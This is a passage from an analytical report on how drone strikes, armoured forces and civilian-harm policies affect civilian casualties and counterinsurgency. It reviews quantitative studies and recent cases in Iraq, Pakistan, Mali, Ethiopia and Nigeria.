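That contact was dangerous, and the 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th Infantry Division. Soldiers told Lyall and Wilson that sharing the danger was part of what persuaded Iraqis to talk to them. Felter and Shapiro (2017) point out in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* that commanders have no clear rule for how much risk their own troops must accept. The law requires commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military value, but does not settle this question.

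Iraqis also considered how long the soldiers would stay. Tips to the 101st and similar units fell towards the end of their tours, because people did not yet trust the replacements and cut ties before the units left. Drones could face the same problem, since a government can move them to another country even faster than it can withdraw a division.

### Do armoured forces kill more civilians?

If soldiers in vehicles can't tell who is an insurgent, they should kill more civilians. Two later studies found no sign of this.

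*Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers with the number of civilians whom governments and rebels deliberately killed between 1989 and 2016. It follows each conflict over time, so lasting differences between countries can't explain the results.

Mehrl found no clear link between armoured vehicles and the number of civilians killed by governments. When an army went from having no armoured vehicles to having nearly five per 100 soldiers, the estimated number of civilians killed by the government fell by about 80, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there could have been no change or an increase. Nor did Mehrl find a link with the number of civilians killed during combat.

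Killings by rebels did rise, by about 190 or 590 depending on which other factors the model included. Mehrl argues that armour strengthens the government, so civilians become less willing to help the rebels, who then use violence to keep control. Governments might also buy more armour when rebels are becoming more violent, which would produce the same pattern.

Mehrl suggests that armour leaves government soldiers with less knowledge of whom to target, but also with less need to terrorise civilians into helping them. These opposite effects on the government's behaviour could cancel out, but the results would look much the same if armour had little effect of either kind.

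Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint*, found that armoured units in Iraq were associated with significantly fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. The study covers American and British battalions from 2004 to 2008, by district and month. Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, estimates that armoured units probably spared hundreds of Iraqis.

Soldiers protected by armour are in less danger, so they can wait before firing back. When someone shoots at a foot patrol in a crowded street, the soldiers have to fire back at once, often at a window or rooftop where they only think the attacker is. If they are losing, they may call in artillery or aircraft. An armoured crew facing rifle fire has more time to look, a commander who can check the target, and a steadier gun. Van Wie and Walden call this "armored restraint", and they expect it only from units that try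 to obey the laws of war.

The study compares units that rotated through the same districts, which removes some differences between places. But commanders may still have used armour in different situations. If residents had already fled the streets where tanks were fighting, there would have been fewer people to hit.

These results are compatible with the idea that soldiers in vehicles learn less, because a tank crew can kill fewer bystanders than a foot patrol and still not find out who planted a bomb. Van Wie and Walden's research on the city of Ramadi suggests how an army might both spare bystanders and gather information. When an American armoured brigade arrived in 2006, insurgents controlled most of the city and carried out close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade first drove them out with tanks and other armoured vehicles. It then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot,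 and violence fell over its nine-month tour.

Local Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in the same period, so the brigade's tactics were not the only cause. But Ramadi shows that an armoured unit could change how it worked without first giving up its vehicles.

### Does the argument apply to drones?

Lyall and Wilson's count of vehicles left out aircraft, so it isn't direct evidence of how drones affect a counterinsurgency campaign. In Pakistan, the United States had no foot patrols in Waziristan for drones to replace. The alternatives to drone strikes there were no strikes, a dangerous American raid or an offensive by the Pakistani army. Information starvation better describes what could happen if a government replaced its soldiers' village patrols with drones.

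Drones also collect information that foot patrols often miss. Singer (2009), in *Wired for War*, compares a drone to a police officer on the beat. A drone can stay over a village for days while its operators learn the daily routine, so they notice a truck that wasn't there yesterday and can trace where it came from. In one case, a drone filmed men firing mortars and driving off. A US patrol stopped the men several miles away. They were unarmed, but they confessed when interrogators showed them the video.

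That case depended on soldiers who could stop the truck and question the men. Without the soldiers, the operators could only have shot the men or let them go. A police officer can also ask the owner of an unfamiliar truck what he is doing, and residents can approach the officer with a complaint or a name.

Drone operators may have more reason for restraint than tank crews, because nobody on the ground can hurt them and they never have to shoot first to save their own lives. This is a reasonable extension of Van Wie and Walden's theory, but they tested it on soldiers in the street, not on remote operators.

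Remote operators can have reasons to hurry even when they are safe. The crew behind the mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul were in no danger, but they feared an attack on others. Operators also face time pressure when troops under fire ask for help.

A drone crew can therefore be more patient than a foot patrol and still understand less of what they see. Whether drones harm trust more than patrols do depends on how the patrols behave. People who have had soldiers break down their doors may be glad to see fewer soldiers, and most of the people from North Waziristan whom Shah interviewed preferred drones to their own army's offensives.

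### Cowardly or strong?

While researching his book on military robots, Singer asked people on different sides how they saw unmanned weapons. A senior official in the George W. Bush administration thought the weapons played to America's strength because "the thing that scares people is our technology".

The editor of a leading Lebanese newspaper disagreed. While a drone flew overhead, he told Singer that the Israelis and Americans were cowards who "send out machines to fight us". He concluded that killing a few of their soldiers would be enough to defeat them.

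If drones mainly frighten people, fewer should join or help an armed group, but if drones make the attacker look afraid of losing soldiers, insurgents have more reason to kill the soldiers who remain. Both reactions could occur in the same place, since a fighter can hide from a drone and despise the people flying it. The charge of cowardice has some practical importance because soldiers in Iraq thought that sharing danger helped them win trust.

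Two quotations can't show which reaction is more common. The official was guessing about people on the other side. The editor lived in a country that had recently been at war with Israel, and disliked both the drones and the people sending them. Someone whose own government was using drones against a feared local militia might see them differently.

### Robots and remote-controlled guns on the ground

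The bomb-disposal robot is probably the easiest military machine for civilians to accept. By 2006, there were more than 2,500 roadside bomb attacks a month in Iraq, and the bombs were a leading cause of casualties among both Iraqi civilians and American troops. A robot that disarmed a bomb also protected the people who lived nearby. American forces entered Iraq with no ground robots and had about 12,000 when Singer spoke in 2009.

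Singer's evidence for the robots' value comes from soldiers. After a bomb destroyed one robot, the unit's commander wrote to the manufacturer that at least he didn't have to write to its mother. His letter shows why troops liked the robots, but not whether Iraqis trusted them. Iraqis had some reason for caution, because insurgents captured at least one robot and sent it back carrying a bomb.

People may object to being watched by drones even when the drones are unarmed. The United Nations mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo began flying unarmed surveillance drones in December 2013 to monitor armed groups and help protect civilians. Comparing the views of people living under these drones with those of people living under armed ones could show how much of the distress in places like Waziristan came from surveillance and how much from fear of a missile. The comparison would have to account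 for who was flying the drones, since a peacekeeping mission may be more welcome than a foreign air force.

In Ukraine, both armies use ground robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and sometimes shoot. The robots work mainly near the front line of a conventional war, where few civilians remain, so their success there is little evidence of how they would affect counterinsurgency. In Gaza, Israeli forces have sent remote-controlled vehicles full of explosives into built-up areas. Civilians there have had much more contact with such machines, but news reports of their fear don't measure how the machines changed their opinions. It would also be hard to separate the effect of one weapon from that of the whole bombardment.

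According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), the Israeli army mounted two remote-controlled guns on a guard tower above the crowded Al-Arub refugee camp in the West Bank and later placed more in the city of Hebron. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier inside the tower selects the target and the ammunition, and software tracks the target and adjusts for wind and distance before firing.

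The army and the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, make much the same case for these guns as Van Wie and Walden make for tanks. They argue that soldiers out of reach of stones and firebombs have less reason to panic, and that a steadier weapon should hit fewer bystanders. The army also says soldiers can aim at less sensitive parts of the body. The newspaper gives no injury figures from before and after the guns arrived, so readers can't check whether the guns reduced harm.

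Residents said the guns fired without warning and had repeatedly covered the camp in gas, and a shopkeeper said people kept their doors and windows shut. In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro said that people feared hackers or misuse and resented being part of a weapons test. In The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*, he also worried that a malfunction could affect many of the hundreds of people who passed the checkpoint.

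Some residents were also unsure who was doing the shooting. A 19-year-old from Al-Arub told Euronews (2022) that a soldier "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". The manufacturer says a person always makes the decision to fire, but someone in the street can see only the gun. People can shout to a soldier that a child is in the way, and may recognise the soldier later if they want to complain.

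These interviews can't show how many residents felt this way, or whether they trusted the army less because of the guns. Israeli forces had killed more than 130 Palestinians in the West Bank that year, and probably few people in the camp trusted the army to begin with. The guns had not replaced soldiers, either. The same 19-year-old described almost nightly clashes in which troops stormed the camp while the guns fired gas over it.

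## What makes civilian reactions to strikes milder or harsher?

The best-supported way for a military to soften civilian reactions is to help the victims. In Afghanistan, insurgents attacked international troops less often where an aid programme had assisted people after civilian casualties. Reactions also depend on which side did the killing, at least in Iraq. In Pakistan, American drones killed far fewer civilians after the United States tightened its rules, though the rules may not explain the whole fall. Most Pakistanis still thought that the strikes killed too many innocent people.

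### A stricter rule against killing civilians

Under President George W. Bush, officials could approve a drone strike with "reasonable certainty", which allowed for some civilian deaths. In May 2013 President Obama announced a stricter standard for places where the United States was not openly at war, such as Pakistan and Yemen. Officials had to show that the target was a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and could not feasibly be captured. They also needed near certainty that they had the right person and that no civilians would be hurt.

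*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes how this changed the approval of strikes. Intelligence officers had to identify a person, not just behaviour that looked like a militant's, which made signature strikes harder to approve. Commanders paid more attention to software that estimates how many bystanders a weapon would harm in a given place. Lawyers compared the expected harm with a limit that depended on the standard in force.

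Officials who had applied the near-certainty standard told Raman and colleagues that it took effect 18 to 30 months before Obama's speech, so the researchers date the change to July 2011. Their totals for Pakistan are the midpoints between the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's lowest and highest counts.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
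| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

The study used a regression discontinuity to test whether the rule caused the fall. This method fits one line to the monthly deaths before July 2011 and another to the deaths afterwards, then measures the gap between the lines at that date. If deaths were already falling slowly, the gap should be small, so a large gap suggests that something changed suddenly.

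With 22 months of data on each side of the change, the gap was about 12 civilian deaths a month, roughly as many as strikes had killed in an average month before the change. By the most cautious of the article's tests, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100. With four years of data on each side, the gap was between 8 and 10 deaths a month, and would appear by chance about 14 times in 100. Researchers usually want fewer than 5.

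The date is also a problem. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search showed that the pattern of deaths changed most clearly around then. Testing for a drop at a date chosen this way makes the drop look more significant than it is. The method also gives most weight to the months closest to the cut-off. The strike on the jirga at Datta Khel, which killed dozens of people, came only four months before the cut-off and could account for a good part of the gap.

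The researchers found no sudden fall in deaths when they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals. They consider this consistent with a policy meant to reduce deaths overall, but officials applied the rule to each strike separately, so its effect should also have been visible in the data on individual strikes.

Other things also changed in these years. Drones improved, militants learned to hide, and many of the most wanted leaders were already dead. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, and the resulting crisis with Pakistan may have made officials more careful regardless of the rule. Raman and colleagues reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed changed suddenly in July 2011. This helps rule out a shortage of targets as the explanation, but not better aim or diplomatic caution. A comparison with a country where the rule did not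 apply would have helped, but they lacked the data to use Afghanistan.

Their estimate that the rule prevented 320 civilian deaths comes from a simulation. For each later strike, the researchers drew a death toll at random from Obama's earlier strikes, which killed an average of 2.8 civilians each, and subtracted the actual toll. The result is how many more civilians would have died if the old pattern had continued, which equals the number of lives the rule saved only if nothing else would have changed that pattern.

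Regan also reports that the civilian share of those killed across Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia fell from possibly more than 20 percent in 2002–2012 to around 4 percent in 2013–2021. The rule probably contributed to this fall, which followed its changes to how officials approved strikes. It is much less clear that the rule improved opinion. Pakistanis had not heard of it, so it could not have reassured them, and most still thought the strikes too deadly a year after Obama's speech.

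Raman and colleagues recommend using the standard in declared wars too, but accept that this would put soldiers at more risk because troops under fire rely on air support. The United States had few troops in Pakistan, so a strict rule endangered fewer soldiers there than it would have in Afghanistan.

### Which side did the killing

*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) tests whether Iraqi civilians blamed foreign troops for every death in the war. If they did, those troops would gain little by being careful. The study compares weekly changes in civilian deaths with changes in insurgent attacks the following week in each of Iraq's 104 districts, using data on almost 169,000 attacks from February 2004 to February 2009. It counts civilians who died when insurgents attacked troops or government targets, but keeps sectarian murders separate.

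Attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces rose after the US-led coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. As in the Afghan study of civilian casualties, Condra and Shapiro assume that who gets hit is largely a matter of chance, so the deaths probably caused the changes. They also found no sign that attacks had changed before the deaths, which would have suggested another cause.

The estimated effect of civilian deaths on later attacks depends heavily on the method. When Condra and Shapiro compared districts with similar recent violence, they found that a typical coalition incident, which killed two civilians, led to about 0.9 extra attacks the next week in an average district. The increase lasted two to five weeks. Their main regression implies about 0.015 extra attacks for the same incident, roughly a sixtieth as many. They point out that the two methods use different samples,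 but neither number is a safe guide to how many attacks a military could prevent.

For insurgents, both methods imply 0.3 to 0.4 fewer attacks after a typical incident in a mid-sized mixed district, though only the regression estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The article's text gives the drop as 3.6, which does not match its table and looks like a misplaced decimal point.

Existing loyalties affected the response. In Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular, the matched comparison shows an especially large rise in attacks after coalition killings, but no clear fall after insurgent ones. In districts with a mix of Sunnis, Shia and Kurds, the regression shows people punishing both sides. (The abstract says that mixed districts did not react against the coalition, but the tables show that they did.)

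The changes in insurgent attacks were mostly in shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours can see insurgents preparing and can report. Tips also depended on who killed the civilians. According to *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, the coalition received about 0.64 fewer tips the next week for each civilian it killed, and about 0.2 more for each civilian insurgents killed. At those rates, the coalition lost about as many tips by killing one civilian as it gained when insurgents killed three.

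These results may not apply to the places where drones have mostly struck, such as Waziristan and Yemen's interior, much of which is rural. The reaction came from Iraq's more urban districts, and attacks did not rise after coalition killings in the more rural ones. The pattern was also less symmetrical in Afghanistan, where Lyall, Blair and Imai found that harm by the NATO-led force, ISAF, reduced support for ISAF, but harm by the Taliban did not increase it.

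A military can try to influence whom civilians blame by publicising what insurgents do. Condra and Shapiro (2014) recommend this in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, and say they found in later work that telling people their country suffers more violence than its neighbours can reduce support for violent groups. This approach should work best on people who have not taken a side, and is likely to fail if the government denies deaths that local people have seen.

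### Payment and aid after harm

The United States and its allies have often paid the families of people they killed or injured. In *The costs of war*, Gregory (2020) puts the total for Afghanistan and Iraq at more than $50 million over two decades. The payments were meant to express sympathy without admitting fault, and critics called them arbitrary and too small. Raman and colleagues report that in 2019 the US military made 71 payments in the two countries, ranging from $131 to $35,000.

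Gregory argues that strategy, more than morality, increasingly shaped the payments as commanders realised how much civilian deaths were harming their own efforts. Researchers can test whether the payments served that strategy.

Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, used records of 4,046 condolence payments that coalition forces made in Iraq and found that insurgent violence fell where they had paid. That result has the same weakness as the Afghan survey's finding on ISAF payments, because soldiers may find it easiest to pay families in places already becoming calmer.

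*Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (Lyall 2019) compares Taliban violence after incidents whose civilian victims did and did not receive aid. The USAID-funded Afghan Civilian Assistance Program investigated 1,061 incidents in which civilians had been hurt and gave aid after about half of them. Lyall argues that the selection was close to random. Where victims received aid, the Taliban carried out an average of 23 percent fewer attacks on ISAF for up to two years, but attacks on Afghan forces and civilians did not fall.

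Aid reduced attacks only on ISAF, which fits better with the idea that it weakened a grievance against the foreigners, or made one harder for the Taliban to exploit, than with the idea that grateful villagers reported insurgents. Arrests based on such reports should have protected Afghan soldiers as well.

The comparison is not a true experiment. If aid workers had trouble reaching villages that were becoming more dangerous, the villages without aid would have suffered more attacks anyway, making aid look more effective than it was. But this bias would have to be large to account for the whole difference, and it would not easily explain why only attacks on ISAF fell.

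Both studies are about money and practical help, so they don't measure what an admission or an honest investigation adds. The cases Human Rights Watch investigated in Yemen suggest that an admission without prompt payment does little to calm people.

### Whose missile, and who agreed to it

Civilians may object more to strikes by a foreign military than to the same strikes by their own. In the 2010 survey of Pakistan's tribal areas (FATA), more people supported drone strikes by Pakistan's military than American ones, and fewer opposed joint military operations than purely American operations.

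Those answers were about mostly hypothetical events. After the Pakistani army attacked North Waziristan in force, most of the displaced people Aqil Shah interviewed preferred the drones. National forces may therefore have an advantage in principle that they can lose by fighting less carefully.

The effect of secrecy is even harder to study. Pakistan's government privately agreed to some strikes while condemning them in public, so its consent could not reassure anyone. Raman and colleagues note that strikes outside declared wars drew the most international criticism, and that human rights groups tracked those strikes closely but largely ignored drones in Iraq and Afghanistan. This describes the reactions of organisations abroad, and villagers may have cared about different things.

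Secrecy probably does its clearest harm by ruling out other remedies. A government cannot apologise for a strike it refuses to acknowledge, and will find it hard to compensate the victims' families or correct a false claim about who died. Christine Fair and others urged the United States to acknowledge the Pakistan campaign for roughly this reason, but nobody has been able to compare strikes that differed only in whether the attacker admitted them.

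### The American system from 2022 to 2026

Regan blames the remaining civilian deaths partly on the US government's failure to make preventing harm a routine part of its work. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which was meant to make this work routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that it called for more careful planning before an attack, including live mapping of where civilians were. The Pentagon then named an official to oversee the work, according to *Pentagon taps official to oversee civilian protection in war zones* (Perez, 2023).

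The civilian protection programme did not last long. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders in 2025 whether to cut it, and that he gutted it even though all of them said to keep it intact. More than a dozen current and former security officials told Allam that the administration had also let lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of people and places they could target.

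The cuts also reached the work that follows a strike. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Software may sort casualty reports faster, but compensation also requires someone to establish who died and find their relatives. Members of Congress warned that the administration might be breaking the law and was endangering American troops (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*).

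The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. This count excludes everyone killed in American airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Rose and Allam report that American missile strikes killed hundreds of civilians in Yemen and Iran after the cuts.

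Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the toll. They may well be right, but the United States was also bombing far more heavily than in the years before, so deaths would probably have risen under any rules. As in July 2011, though in the opposite direction, the policy and the war changed at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

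By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme. The next month it sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians in war, even though the United States had co-founded the group that met (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Which conditions have the strongest evidence?

Aid and payment rank highest among the factors that affect how civilians react to strikes. Lyall's comparison comes closest to an experiment, and weaker evidence from Iraq and the Afghan survey supports the same conclusion.

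Reactions may also depend on which side killed the civilians. In Iraq, attacks and tips both changed as expected if civilians blame the side responsible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and the pattern is mainly urban.

The strictness of the rules ranks third. Tighter rules probably saved lives in Pakistan, but Raman and colleagues measured deaths, not how people reacted to them. Jason Lyall's work on air strikes in Afghanistan gives reason to doubt that tighter rules make reactions milder, since insurgents attacked more after a strike whether or not it had killed anyone.

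Who fires, and with whose consent, comes last, because the evidence is mostly answers to hypothetical questions.

None of the studies of aid, payment or blame is specifically about drones. The aid and payment studies cover wars in which soldiers or aid workers could reach many of the victims. The United States could rarely do that in Waziristan or the Yemeni countryside.

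## What happens when governments use drones against insurgents at home?

Countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019 generally suffered less terrorism afterwards. Many more governments have since bought them to fight insurgents at home. In Mali, Ethiopia and Nigeria, government drone strikes have killed hundreds of civilians without ending the insurgencies. Journalists and human rights groups have documented many of these deaths, but there is much less evidence of how the strikes changed what local people think or which side they support.

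### How armed drones became affordable

Until about 2015, the United States, Britain and Israel were almost the only countries using large armed drones that can fly for many hours, as Inkstick's *Deep Dive* notes. In *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), Drone Wars UK, a British group that tracks and campaigns against these weapons, counts 48 countries that have them. The group now ranks Turkey as the main exporter, and its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 24 countries that got their first armed drones from Turkey after the start of 2021. China and Iran also sell them.

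The best-known Turkish model, the Bayraktar TB2, can fly for more than 20 hours and carries up to four laser-guided missiles. According to HumAngle's *The Human Price of Turkish AI-Powered Drone Rush Across Africa* (2026), one TB2 usually costs $2 million to $5 million, compared with about $28 million for an American Reaper. The saving is smaller in practice because buyers also need ground stations, weapons and training. With those included, Poland paid about $11 million per drone and Romania about $18 million.

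Turkish drones also come with fewer political conditions. In 2022, members of the US Congress held up a sale of attack helicopters to Nigeria because of abuses by its security forces. Turkey says its contracts forbid buyers from targeting civilians, but it has not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which restricts sales that could contribute to war crimes. A voluntary agreement on missile technology puts its strictest controls on aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the TB2 falls below that limit.

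Even a handful of drones is a big change for a government with few working aircraft. But Kurtz, Lacher and Tull argue in *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (2025) that drones give such a government a clear advantage only when the rebels have no drones or air defences of their own, fight in the open and have nowhere to hide.

Chad comes closest to meeting these conditions, because its rebels have usually attacked in long columns of vehicles from neighbouring countries. Chad struck rebel bases in Libya soon after buying Turkish drones in 2023. The main group there scattered, but Libyan forces were also attacking and arresting its members. Most insurgents, however, live among civilians, and rebels who start out in the open can change their tactics.

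### Less terrorism in eighteen countries

Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied all 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019. Earlier research mostly covered the short-term effects of American strikes in Pakistan. They looked at terrorism year by year, which should also capture any blowback that takes months to develop.

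The researchers compared each country's terrorism before and after it got drones. Their main method, two-way fixed effects, adjusts for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. Suppose a country suffered 17 attacks a year before it bought drones and 9 a year afterwards, while attacks in similar countries fell from 17 to 15. The researchers would attribute a drop of six attacks a year to the drones, because attacks would probably have fallen by two anyway. They also adjusted for civil war, income, type of government, American counterterrorism aid and terrorism in neighbouring countries.

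Getting armed drones was associated with about six fewer terrorist attacks a year (a 35 percent drop) and 31 fewer deaths (a 75 percent drop). In *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, a summary for The Washington Post, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) say that these numbers vary with the choice of model, so they are more confident that terrorism fell than about how much it fell.

Those percentages imply that a typical country in the study would otherwise have had about 17 attacks a year. Pakistan averaged about a thousand a year between 2006 and 2016. The average result may therefore be weak evidence of what drones do in a country with a large insurgency.

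The timing of purchases could also make drones look more effective than they are. If governments buy drones when terrorism is unusually bad, terrorism will often fall afterwards whatever they do. They may recruit more soldiers or bring in foreign advisers at the same time. Because all 18 countries eventually had drones, the method partly compares late buyers with early ones, which can distort the estimate if the effect of drones grows or fades over time.

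Only 11 of the 18 countries had carried out a drone strike by 2019. Some of the fall in terrorism could have come from militants hiding in anticipation of strikes that never came, or it could have had nothing to do with drones. The data end before Mali and Burkina Faso received their first Turkish drones in 2022, and so leave out some of the governments that have since used drones most heavily at home.

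Schwartz and Fuhrmann conclude that their findings strengthen the case that the benefits of drones outweigh the drawbacks. But their study measured terrorism, not how many civilians the governments that own the drones killed. That number can be large compared with 31 lives a year. Reuters' *Burkina, Mali troops kill more civilians than jihadists do, data shows* (2026) reports that drone and other air strikes on civilians by Mali's armed forces killed 155 people in 2025.

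### Mali

Mali has been at war since 2012 with two overlapping sets of rebels, Tuareg-led separatists in the north and jihadists. The separatists now fight as the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA). The strongest jihadist group is JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate. The officers who took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 turned to Russia for help, and received their first Turkish TB2 drones in late 2022.

Kurtz and colleagues report that Mali's drone strikes rose from 21 in the year to September 2023 to 48 in the next year. About three-quarters of the strikes hit the north, where the desert offers little cover and the army has few bases. About 60 percent of the casualties were reportedly civilians. In two years, the government announced only one successful strike on an important leader, a Tuareg commander.

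On 25 April 2026, the rebels launched attacks across Mali that killed the defence minister and hit the capital's main airport. More than three years of drone strikes had not stopped them from preparing an offensive on that scale. The army and its Russian allies responded with many more strikes. Reuters' *Mali Forces, Russian Backers Kill Scores of Civilians in Drone Strikes* (2026) gives figures from ACLED, an organisation that monitors conflicts.

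| April to August | Drone strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 47 | 94 | 2.0 |

More civilians died because there were more strikes, not because each strike was deadlier. Mali's average is close to the 2.3 civilians killed per strike in Pakistan before the United States tightened its rules. If ACLED missed some desert strikes that killed nobody, Mali's true average would be lower.

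Crewed aircraft also killed civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) attributes a June attack that killed eight civilians in the village of Kyrnia to a crewed Russian jet.

State television regularly broadcasts footage of the drone strikes and presents them as precise attacks on terrorists. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), an investigation by the research group Bellingcat and the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, checked some of this footage. It pinpointed more than a dozen strikes and compared the official account with satellite images, videos from the ground and witness reports.

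In July 2025, state television showed a drone destroying what it called a terrorist supply vehicle in the northern town of Zouera. In the footage, somebody walks near the vehicle just before the missile hits. The explosion sets fire to the structure next to the vehicle, and several people run away. A video filmed afterwards shows human remains inside the burnt structure. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the strike killed four people, three of them girls.

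State television also broadcast two strikes on the town of Amasrakad in March 2024. Amnesty International found that the strikes killed at least 13 civilians, including seven children, according to Africanews' *HRW accuses Wagner of killing civilians with Malian army* (2024).

Bellingcat found that Mali's government presented drone strikes that killed children as clean successes. It could study only strikes that somebody had filmed, so its cases don't show how often Mali's drones kill civilians. Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher on the Sahel, told Bellingcat that the strikes fitted a pattern of "guilt by location", in which the military may target people because of where they are. American signature strikes relied on a similar inference.

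In September 2026, a drone strike killed eight men in the village of Guélédié, according to a Human Rights Watch account in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Villagers had gathered under a tree where a man sold internet access through a Starlink satellite dish. JNIM had a base in the village, and its fighters often used the same connection. The drone circled for about an hour before it fired. The army said it had hit terrorists hiding under vegetation with satellite equipment.

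Witnesses said all the dead were civilians. More than 100 JNIM fighters had been in the village, but they left the area around the dish after warning residents over WhatsApp that a drone might strike it. A health worker said the local army commander refused to let him evacuate the wounded and told him not to help them, saying they were JNIM fighters. The wounded eventually reached a hospital.

If this account is right, the insurgents tried to protect the villagers, while the government bombed the villagers and then tried to stop them from getting medical care. That would be a serious defeat for the government under both the hearts-and-minds and the information theories of counterinsurgency. The account comes from three witnesses in a village where JNIM has a base, so they had reason to speak well of the group. Médecins Sans Frontières treated four people with severe burns, one of whom died,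 which supports the claim about the injuries but not the claim about the warning.

A month later, a strike near the border with Mauritania killed 13 people in a nomadic camp. A local human rights official said they were Tuareg civilians sleeping in two tents, according to ABC News' *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say* (2026). The army said it had confirmed that they were terrorists who had hidden their motorcycles away from their meeting place, but the official said the motorcycles belonged to the family. According to a Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica, based on many local sources, six of the dead were children.

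Both sides agree that there were motorcycles, but insurgents and herders both ride them and use many of the same roads, markets and phone connections. In June 2026 a drone killed eight people in a vehicle on the way to a weekly fair, according to another Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica, and in August a strike on a cattle market killed six men. A drone's camera can show that people have gathered, but usually not why. American operators could sometimes combine what they saw with intercepted calls and other intelligence. Kurtz and colleagues say that the forces in African civil wars usually have to identify targets without that intelligence.

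### Ethiopia and Nigeria

Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery* (2025) counted more than 943 civilians killed in at least 50 drone attacks in Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan between November 2021 and November 2024. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, rounds this up to at least a thousand.

The count averages about 19 deaths per attack, but it covers only attacks known to have killed civilians, so it doesn't measure how deadly the average strike was. It also includes Sudan, where two armies are fighting for control of the state.

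Ethiopia accounts for about half of the total, with nearly 500 deaths in at least 26 attacks. The government used TB2s against rebels in the northern region of Tigray. Since 2023 it has used drones in the neighbouring Amhara region against the Fano, an ethnic militia that has retreated into the mountains.

HumAngle, a Nigerian news organisation, interviewed local people about several of the Amhara strikes and examined footage. In November 2024, strikes hit a market, a school and a health centre in the town of Arge, and residents counted 50 bodies. Residents and local media said a drone killed more than 100 people in the town of Gedeb in April 2025. The government said both attacks had hit Fano fighters, but it admitted that a drone strike that killed about 40 members of an allied militia was a mistake.

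The strike on the allied militia is useful evidence because the government would have wanted to avoid hitting its own allies and had little reason to invent the incident. If its drone operators could not recognise fighters on their own side, they would probably also struggle to distinguish Fano fighters from civilians.

Nigeria's worst drone disaster came in December 2023, when two strikes hit people celebrating a Muslim festival in the village of Tudun Biri. The strikes killed at least 85 civilians, and as many as 125 according to some reports. The authorities called it an intelligence error.

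Poor operator training only partly explains such mistakes. HumAngle blames it for many of them. Ukraine has sent TB2 crews on courses lasting about three months, and experts told HumAngle that the short courses many African crews receive do not prepare them to tell civilians from fighters. But Nigeria has the best-documented training in sub-Saharan Africa. It sent 46 officers and soldiers on a course in Turkey between May and September 2022. Crews who did not take that course may have carried out the Tudun Biri strikes, and a well-trained crew can still hit the wrong people if its intelligence is wrong.

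Governments also differ in whether they admit such mistakes. Togo publicly apologised after a drone strike in 2022 killed seven civilians whom its forces had mistaken for jihadists. Ethiopia and Mali have usually denied killing civilians, which makes it hard for them to compensate the victims.

### Pakistan's own strikes

Pakistan's army first used an armed drone of its own against militants in 2015. In March 2025, a drone strike near Katlang, in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, killed about ten people. The provincial government acknowledged that civilians were among the dead, and protesters laid bodies on a motorway. Two months later, an apparent drone attack killed four children near Mir Ali in North Waziristan, and thousands joined a sit-in beside the bodies. The army denied responsibility and blamed the Pakistani Taliban.

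Residents had reason to suspect the army, but its denial could have been true, because militants in the province were also using drones. Police in the nearby district of Bannu reported several attacks that summer in which militants dropped explosives from small quadcopters. Without weapon fragments or flight records, people may be unable to tell who attacked them.

The army is fighting separatists in the south-western province of Balochistan. In autumn 2025, activists accused it of killing civilians in drone strikes around the town of Zehri. Few independent reporters can work in the province, so these claims are even harder to check.

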